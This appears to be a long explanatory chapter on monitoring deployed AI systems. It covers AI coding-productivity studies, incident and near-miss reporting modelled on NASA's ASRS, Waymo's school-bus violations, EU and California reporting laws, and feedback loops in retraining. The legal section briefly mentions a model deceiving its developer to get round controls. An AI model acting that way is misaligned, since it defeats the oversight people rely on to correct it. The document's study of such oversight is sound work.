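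Developers who adopted AI early had already been much more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated its effect. He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among users) − (change among non-users over the same months)

Suppose AI users go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, and non-users from 12 to 15. Users now produce twice as much as non-users and ten more than before, but the estimated effect is 10 − 3 = 7. This assumes that both groups would have gained three without AI. If both would instead have grown by 25%, users would have reached 25 without AI, and the estimated effect is five. He and colleagues used percentage growth, and they checked that developers' output had not been rising faster than their co-workers' before the developers adopted AI.

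The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes across the company, which could include some benefits of AI. Other versions of the analysis put the average effect since adoption anywhere from 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were not statistically significant, so it is clearer that AI raised output than by how much.

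People do not seem to have inflated the number, for instance by splitting one change into several, although a published target can encourage this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But people have to notice a fault before they can undo it, and they were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests grew, developers also had more faults to deal with, and the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40% at the April 2026 level of AI use. The company measured success by counting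 accepted changes, which would not have shown the change in how people reviewed them.

### From written code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to finished software and its users. Many developers use AI privately, so an apparent non-user might be using it too. The researchers therefore matched each new user of an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

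People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to tools without AI. Adopters of Docker, which packages software, were 23% more active in the long run. For AI agents that work alongside the developer, the increase was 109%, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of that increase.

With all the AI tools together, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. The loss of human review at He and colleagues' company fits this explanation.

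The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, so a person who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time programmer. For agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. Weighted by each quarter's earlier output, the total rose by only about 70%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that the oldest tools, which only complete lines as a programmer types, raised commits by 36%. In randomised trials of such a tool with 4,867 developers at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that developers given the tool completed 26% more tasks. The two results are compatible, but the trials' margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way, and there is no randomised comparison here for the newer agents.

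The two teams also explain the growth in AI's benefits differently. He and colleagues found that output rose with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated, which suggests that practice helps. Demirer and colleagues point to better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the gains were steady for months and then rose sharply when a stronger model was released. Early users of line completion, whose model had not changed, showed no such growth. This supports the second explanation, but in both studies developers were gaining practice as new models were released. An invented release date tested by He and colleagues also appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

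Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though barely in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The data cannot yet separate these explanations, and they leave out software that companies build for their own staff.

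## Reports of incidents and near misses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so these events did not affect Waymo's low published crash rates. But they led engineers to a fault in the driving software that could have killed a child.

A detailed account of one failure proves that the failure is possible, and investigators can sometimes use it to find the cause. It cannot show how common the failure is, which evaluators can measure with statistics such as crash rates. Near misses are especially useful because they usually outnumber accidents, and the people involved are still alive to explain what they saw and did.

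### How aviation learns from near misses

Shneiderman's model for this kind of reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. A crash led to its creation, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

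The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for ASRS, but NASA runs it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency expected to learn more if people could report to a body that would keep them anonymous. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, may report an unsafe event or a hazard. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone.

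People who report also get some protection if the FAA hears about the event in another way. It may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- They broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that they are unqualified.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
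- They sent NASA a report within ten days.

A pilot who mistakenly strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. They remove anything that could identify people and assign standard codes to the reports that need full analysis, so that others can search for them. NASA then returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, destroys the original report and adds the coded version to a public database.

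If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. In response to one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

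NASA also says the system contributed to bigger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so others have to investigate them before treating them as fact.

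Even a large collection of reports doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reported that investigators found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, about 13 a day. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have consulted at any time. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had not analysed such data sufficiently or acted in time. Local controllers had also raised concerns, without result.

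### What AI reporting lacks

There are many places to report AI incidents, but few offer the conditions that make ASRS work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both accept reports from anyone and review them, but neither gives people an incentive to report. An engineer who realises that an update has made a product more dangerous, or a nurse who has followed bad advice from a model, generally has no neutral body to tell and no promise of leniency.

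AI also lacks a dedicated independent investigator. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up Chatzipanagiotis's argument that reporting under the EU's AI Act would work better if it were separate from legal liability and if independent authorities investigated incidents. Aviation separates airlines, regulators and investigators. Without that separation, companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators use them for political ends.

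Investigators would need evidence, and most of it belongs to the companies that develop and deploy AI systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems. If they don't share this data, outsiders cannot study the causes of incidents. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on incident monitoring.

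A reporting system modelled on ASRS would suit professionals better than the general public. Pilots know which altitude the controller assigned, so they can usually tell when they have made a mistake. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never find out, and a promise of leniency will not help them notice. A team still has to check a sample of answers to find those errors.

### Four channels for AI incidents

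| Channel | Who supplies the reports | What counts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, often using news stories; editors review them | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Events that nobody made public |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles, summarised by AI | Actual harm, and separately, hazards that could plausibly cause harm | Events that journalists did not cover |
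| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Companies, under a federal order | Crashes | Dangerous driving that ends without a crash |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals by law, others by choice | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Errors that nobody traces to the device |

These definitions affect what evaluators can learn. If a driverless car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the event could appear in the AI Incident Database as a near harm and in the OECD monitor as a hazard, but it would not require a crash report.

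Even within one database, it can be hard to say what counts as a single incident. The title of the OECD page *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) describes one blocked ambulance, but the page's explanation of why the story qualifies also cites cars failing to stop for school buses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD monitor tends to include such composite stories alongside separate incidents, and that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title.

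Both databases depend heavily on the news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that this favours events that are novel, emotional or deadly over technical failures that hurt nobody. Reports can also take days, weeks or months to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot are probably under-counted because they rarely involve a single event to report. The study's accounts all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from children. The databases are therefore useful for finding out what kinds of harm can happen, which is mainly how researchers have used them. It is much harder to find a product that a company changed because of an entry.

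Crash reports reach regulators more directly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars behave near schools.

A crash report does not prove a fault, however. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that NHTSA would also examine the car's intended behaviour around schools. The car may have been going too fast for a street full of children, even if it braked better than a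 person would have.

Reports about medical devices can lead to recalls, in which the manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of the devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

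That early peak supports close monitoring in the first year, but the figure probably exaggerates it. Devices authorised in 2024 had been on the market for less than a year, so any recall of them had to be early. The 6.3% is a share of devices, not of patients. A recall also depends on someone connecting a problem to the software. If a model misses a tumour that a doctor finds two years later, neither the doctor nor the patient may think to report the model.

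### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it fails and how many of the failures they report:

reports = uses × incident rate × reporting rate

Suppose a company receives 40 reports one year and 60 the next. If people reported 5% of incidents in the first year, there were 800 incidents (40 / 0.05). If a new reporting button raised that share to 15% in the second year, there were 400 (60 / 0.15), so incidents halved even though reports rose by half. If use of the product also doubled, the rate of incidents per use fell by three-quarters.

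Aviation has the same problem. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports NASA's view that the rise after 2020 was a good sign. NASA may well be right, since people who trust a system use it more. But the 2023 total was slightly lower than the 2019 total, and the pandemic had grounded many flights in between, so much of the rise probably came from the return of normal traffic.

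Public attention also distorts reports of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, which can make growing use look more harmful than it is. Once AI is routine, journalists may cover fewer individual failures. Companies' own figures have a different bias, because a company that invests in finding abuse will report more of it.

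Large and famous companies also attract more reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company listed with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo. Judging whose products are safer would also require figures on how much people use each product and how often they report incidents.

An evaluator can estimate the reporting rate by comparing two independent records of the same events. Suppose cameras on school buses catch 20 illegal passes, the car company's monitoring finds 30, and 15 appear in both records. The cameras caught half of the company's 30 events, so if they caught half of all events, the total is about 20 / 0.5 = 40. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases.

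An absence of reports is also hard to interpret. As in a staged release, seeing no incidents in n uses rules out only rates above about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 30,000 uses without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. This limit holds only if people notice and report every incident. If they report only a share r of incidents, the limit becomes 3/(r × n). At a reporting rate of 5%, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 500 after 30,000 uses without a report.

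### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past children who were getting off. NHTSA's file for *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency knew of only this incident, but judged it very likely that there had been others because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

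By late November 2025, the Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 cases of Waymo's self-driving cars illegally passing its school buses since the start of the school year. According to School Transportation News, the district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who did this. The cameras gave the public a record that did not depend on the company reporting the incidents, journalists uncovering them or a crash occurring.

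Waymo was also investigating. According to the company's account, filed as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its monitoring detected an event on 22 September, and in October engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause. The software already had a feature to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

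A crash rate could not have revealed this conflict between two sensible rules. Once Waymo's engineers understood it, they could correct every car quickly. The company decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, although all of them already had the repair. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions and that it knew of 12 related citations.

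The problem continued after the correction. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a letter in which the district said that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the software had been updated. Installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but this cannot explain what happened in January, after installation was complete.

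At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these facts as preliminary findings and does not yet name a cause.

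The repair to the driving software was therefore not enough, because a car could still pass a bus if a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo may need to change what the assistants see, how it trains them, or whether a single "No" can make a car that has already stopped drive on. If the audit trail had recorded only the car's movements, engineers would have missed the assistant's mistake and might have gone back to the wrong part of the system.

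Five other vehicles, at least four of them ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus that morning. According to NHTSA's file, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison is relevant to the overall risk, but unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in shared software can repeat across thousands of cars.

Further events occurred on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, on 25 March. By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 incidents. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause.

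The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. In November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so. Waymo continued to operate. Its spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and that their behaviour around buses had improved. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and notes that it could also put safety drivers in the cars.

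Waymo's crash record is a fair argument against taking its cars off the road altogether, since some passengers would then travel with more dangerous drivers. It is a weaker argument against pausing service in one city for a few hours on school days while engineers look for the cause of a known danger to children. A company could decide in advance when to pause, for example after a second violation of the same kind.

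In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if most of the incidents happened during the winter.

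The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much Waymo's reply proves. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country. Suppose 1,000 of the buses they meet each week have cameras, and there were 20 school weeks between March and November. If every violation led to a citation, no citations in those 20,000 encounters would put the violation rate below about 1 in 6,700. At the same 1,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks of autumn 2025 would be a rate of about 1 in 580. On these assumptions, the cars have improved a great deal. NHTSA can replace the assumptions with real figures by asking Waymo how many stopped buses its cars met and comparing its logs with the schools' recordings.

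### Legal duties to report

Most AI systems have no outside observer like the school district with cameras on every bus. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to report some failures themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a reporting system for AI as a first step towards using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation, and cited ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. A few months later, California included a reporting duty in SB 53. The EU had already included one in Article 73 of its AI Act.

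| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
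| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its threshold is very high because it defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state must publish anonymous summaries of the reports each year from January 2027, so the public cannot yet use them to judge how many incidents companies disclose.

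Article 73 covers far more ordinary harms, such as one patient's serious injury, but only if the system is in the high-risk category. The EU has postponed the duties for that category to December 2027 and August 2028, so few providers, if any, are likely to report under Article 73 before then. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the third draft of the code of practice for those models, which committed companies to reconstructing the chain of events as far as possible and analysing its root cause.

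The EU's ordinary deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from the day the provider learns of it, but the provider must report only if there is a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. A company with poor records may struggle to establish either the link or its likelihood.

Neither law covers most near misses. The main exception is SB 53's rule on deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, even if nobody is hurt. An event like the one before the TWA crash, in which a dangerous mistake happened to do no damage, would usually not have to be reported under either law. Companies can still share such events voluntarily, but neither law offers them the combination of confidentiality and leniency that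 persuades pilots to report.

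## Turning findings into changes, and checking that the changes helped

After Waymo repaired its driving software, one of its cars still passed a stopped school bus because a remote assistant had given it a wrong answer. A team that finds a problem has to work out the cause, choose a remedy that fits it, and check the result. Many teams have no plan for this stage. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was unclear what to do once monitoring found an anomaly. They also wanted teams to set limits in advance that would trigger a review or correction.

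### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the evidence shows | Likely remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks cases well but gives too many false alarms, or too few warnings | Change the alert threshold | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
| The output is right, but people see it late or misread it | Change the interface | Experienced users have to relearn the screen |
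| People rely on the system in the wrong cases | Train the users | The benefit may fade, or leave with the staff |
| The inputs have changed, or the correct answers for them have | Retrain the model | Recent data may reflect the system's own effects |
| The trouble began with an update | Roll back to the previous version | The old faults return |
| Serious harm continues and nobody can stop it | Withdraw the system | People lose whatever benefit it gave |

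Suppose nurses ignore most of a hospital's sepsis warnings. If the warnings are usually wrong, the hospital needs a better model or a higher threshold. If they are right but arrive late, engineers have to speed up the software, as they did at Penda Health. If they are right and on time but the nurses don't believe them, the hospital could show the nurses how past warnings turned out. Retraining the model would help only in the first case.

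A threshold is often the cheapest thing to change. Let p be a patient's risk, M the harm that a timely warning would prevent, and F the harm of a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should warn at any risk above 10%. This rule requires accurate probabilities, so if only 5% of the patients with a stated risk of 10% fall ill, the team should correct the probabilities before applying it. If the model ranks patients no better than chance, no choice of threshold will make its warnings useful.

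A team can roll back quickly if it has kept the old version, along with its instructions and thresholds. OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT's users to the earlier GPT-4o. But the old version may do no better than the new one if the world has changed since it was current. The remaining option is then to withdraw the system. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mention a sepsis model that was taken out of service after COVID-19 changed the data it received.

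### Checking that the change helped

Teams tend to act when results are at their worst, and such results often improve without help. Suppose 20 clinics use the same system, each has a true error rate of 5%, and the team labels 200 cases a month at each. By chance alone, the clinic with the worst result in a given month will typically show an error rate of about 8%. If the team trains the staff there, the next month's figure will probably be close to 5% even if the training did nothing.

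The team can avoid this mistake by picking several clinics with poor results and randomly choosing which ones get the training first. It should also measure anything the change might have made worse, such as the number of missed cases after raising a threshold to reduce false alarms. A team under pressure may have to change the threshold, the screen and the training in the same week, but then it can measure only their combined effect.

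### Turning a failure into a test

Software teams that fix a fault usually add a regression test, which fails if the fault comes back. For an AI system, the team takes the failed case from the audit trail, including any earlier messages that affected it, and removes personal details. It then writes down what an acceptable output must do and adds variations of the case, so that a later version can't pass by handling only the original wording. Every new version must pass the test before release.

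Because outputs vary between runs, the team has to run each test many times. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^59).

A useful test also covers the whole chain of events. For the school buses, one simulation could place a car behind a bus with its stop arm out, and a second could repeat the scene with the remote assistant wrongly answering "No". The car fails if it drives on in either simulation.

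Rao and colleagues cite a proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to compare results from before and after release, so that each improves the other. If tests predict failure in 2% of cases and users encounter it in 6%, the tests probably leave out something users do. Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Developers who train a model on the test cases will get high scores that reveal little, so somebody else should keep a separate set and update it with recent failures.

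### When a more accurate update makes decisions worse

People who use a system for months learn where it fails. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to that knowledge when the system changes. In their experiment, which members of the team describe in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, people worked on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI system and had to learn when to trust it. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one. The joint performance of people and AI fell when the new system made errors on cases that the old one had got right, but people benefited from the improvement when it avoided such errors.

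For example, suppose a doctor sees 300 older and 700 younger patients, and is right 90% of the time when deciding alone. The old model is right for 95% of older patients and 80% of younger ones, so the doctor has learned to follow it only for older patients. The new model is right for 88% of older patients and 95% of younger ones.

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Old model alone | 845 |
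| Doctor with old model | 915 |
| New model alone | 929 |
| Doctor with new model and old habits | 894 |
| Doctor with new model and new habits | 935 |

The update would have passed a test of the model alone, because the model improved by more than eight percentage points, but the doctor's decisions became worse.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it keeps the old version's correct answers:

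compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the new model must be wrong about at least 21 older patients the old one was right about, so its compatibility is at most 824/845, or 97.5%. An update can therefore have a high compatibility score and still be harmful if the new errors fall where people have stopped checking.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

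training loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

The penalty applies only to cases that the old model got right, and a larger λ gives it more weight. In data from three high-stakes fields, ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. With the penalty, developers could at first gain compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains required giving up more accuracy. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailored the penalty to individual users. One version of the method improved the trade-off by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

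The assembly line was a simplified task, so the experiment can't show how long a doctor would take to adjust. Compatibility also has a drawback if it keeps a less accurate model in use. In the example, the best result comes from the incompatible update and a doctor who knows about it. Developers should at least tell users which kinds of cases the new version handles less reliably. They can identify these by comparing the two versions' errors group by group.

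### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A medical model that works well can make its future training data misleading. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 60% risk of death, and early treatment reduces the number who die from 60 to 30. A model retrained on those patients' records would put the risk for similar patients at 30%. If the hospital acts only on risks above 50%, it would no longer treat such patients early, and deaths would return to 60 in every 100. Retraining on the new records would raise the estimate to 60% again, and the cycle could repeat.

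Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining models on records that the models' own use had changed, using data from 130,000 patients at hospitals in New York and Boston. In one test, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict deaths. To imitate its use in the next period, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained the model on the altered records. They repeated this through the remaining periods, each time setting the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

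Even when using the model prevented only 5% of the deaths it had correctly predicted, one round of retraining reduced its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it gives no alert, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

That first round overstates the usual loss of specificity, because specificity was unusually low in that period even without the altered records. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the model prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when it prevented half. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models in the published version of the study lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

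The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients the model had correctly judged safe, and that those patients would die. Deaths among people who look healthy are hard to predict, so this assumption may explain part of the loss. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining also did harm when there was little or no neglect. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a working hospital, where its size would depend on how often staff act on warnings and how well the treatment works.

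One model can also make the training data for another less reliable. Preventing kidney injury prevents some later deaths, so using a model that predicts kidney injury changes the records from which a model that predicts death learns. When Vaid and colleagues trained a new death model on such records, its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 if the kidney model had prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, and to 0.54 if it had prevented half.

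Using two models together caused a different problem, because treatment prompted by one can make the other's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, the share of predictions that were still valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. When they acted on 10%, the shares hardly changed. Hospitals could issue new predictions after every change of treatment, at some expense.

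Two remedies for the problems caused by retraining have helped, but neither fully restored performance. In the first, hospitals record which warnings staff acted on and give this information to the model, but Vaid and colleagues found that the model then depended too heavily on it. The second leaves out the treated patients, which removes many of the sickest people from the data. Avoiding retraining altogether does not solve the problem, since patients and treatments change.

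*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) proposes that the model instead predict the outcome that would have occurred if the hospital had never deployed it. In the example, the right prediction would stay at 60% however many patients the staff saved. Under the method's assumptions, retraining would leave such a model roughly unchanged. The method needs data from both before and after deployment, so a hospital should save the earlier data before it deploys the system. The model would also score too low on a simple accuracy check, because it would predict 60 deaths and staff would see 30.

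### When predictions decide what gets recorded

A prediction can also determine where people look. Police find more crime in the places they patrol, and software that learns from those findings may send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop with one officer and two districts. Each district starts with some recorded crimes. Every day, the officer visits one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, that district's count rises by one.

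If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B, a sensible split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but in the long run the model sends all of them there. This happens because visits to B add records, which lead to more visits to B, while A's smaller total grows more and more slowly. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the final split depends on the initial records and luck, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

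Ensign and colleagues then used figures from Oakland, California, where the two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but it eventually got all of them. Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because those reports don't depend on where police go. With equal weight on residents' reports and police discoveries, the team's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, still more than the share that the drug-use estimates suggested.

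The remedy is to discard records in proportion to how often police visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that police discover there and 10% of those in B. With the same crime rate c in both districts, the two then contribute equally:

0.9 × c × 0.1 = 0.1 × c × 0.9

With this change, the simplified model settled near the correct split. In year-long simulations, the commercial system PredPol did too, though its predictions remained noisy.

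The correction adjusts only for how often police visit. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one district, or residents of another are reluctant to call the police, the records will still be biased. Ensign and colleagues assumed that discovered and reported crime both follow the true rate, and acknowledge that the remedy might otherwise fail. The correction also can't create data about a place that police never visit. A force could collect some by sending a small share of patrols to random places, just as a bank could approve a few random applicants it would normally refuse, but both would have to accept somewhat worse results.

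### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these problems a common mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

next model = the model with the lowest average error on data produced under the current model

A model is performatively stable if this rule returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never reach a stable model. In the hospital example, a small change in predicted risk can move patients across the 50% threshold and double the number who die, so the warnings can keep switching on and off indefinitely.

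Their simplest example can be put in terms of loans. Suppose a group of borrowers repays 70% of its loans when a bank predicts 50%, and each ten-point increase in the prediction raises repayment by two points because the bank offers cheaper loans. If the bank predicts 70%, repayment is 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, and repayment rises to 74.8%. Prediction and repayment meet at 75%, the stable prediction.

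The stable prediction does not have the lowest error. If p is the share who repay and f is the prediction, the average squared error is

p × (1 − p) + (p − f)²

At 75%, the error is 0.188. If the bank predicts 83.3%, repayment rises to 76.7% and the error falls to 0.183. The prediction is too high, but it makes the borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. Here the borrowers gain from cheaper loans. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A low error is therefore poor evidence that a system is good for the people it makes predictions about.

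Newer theory gives more reason for optimism about retraining when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't change, such as the quality of a video. Suppose people would watch a video for ten minutes on its merits, and each minute of predicted viewing adds 1.5 minutes because the platform displays the video more prominently. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives predictions of 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes, and they keep growing.

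Hardt controls this growth by penalising large predictions, which is called regularisation:

next prediction = (10 + 1.5 × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

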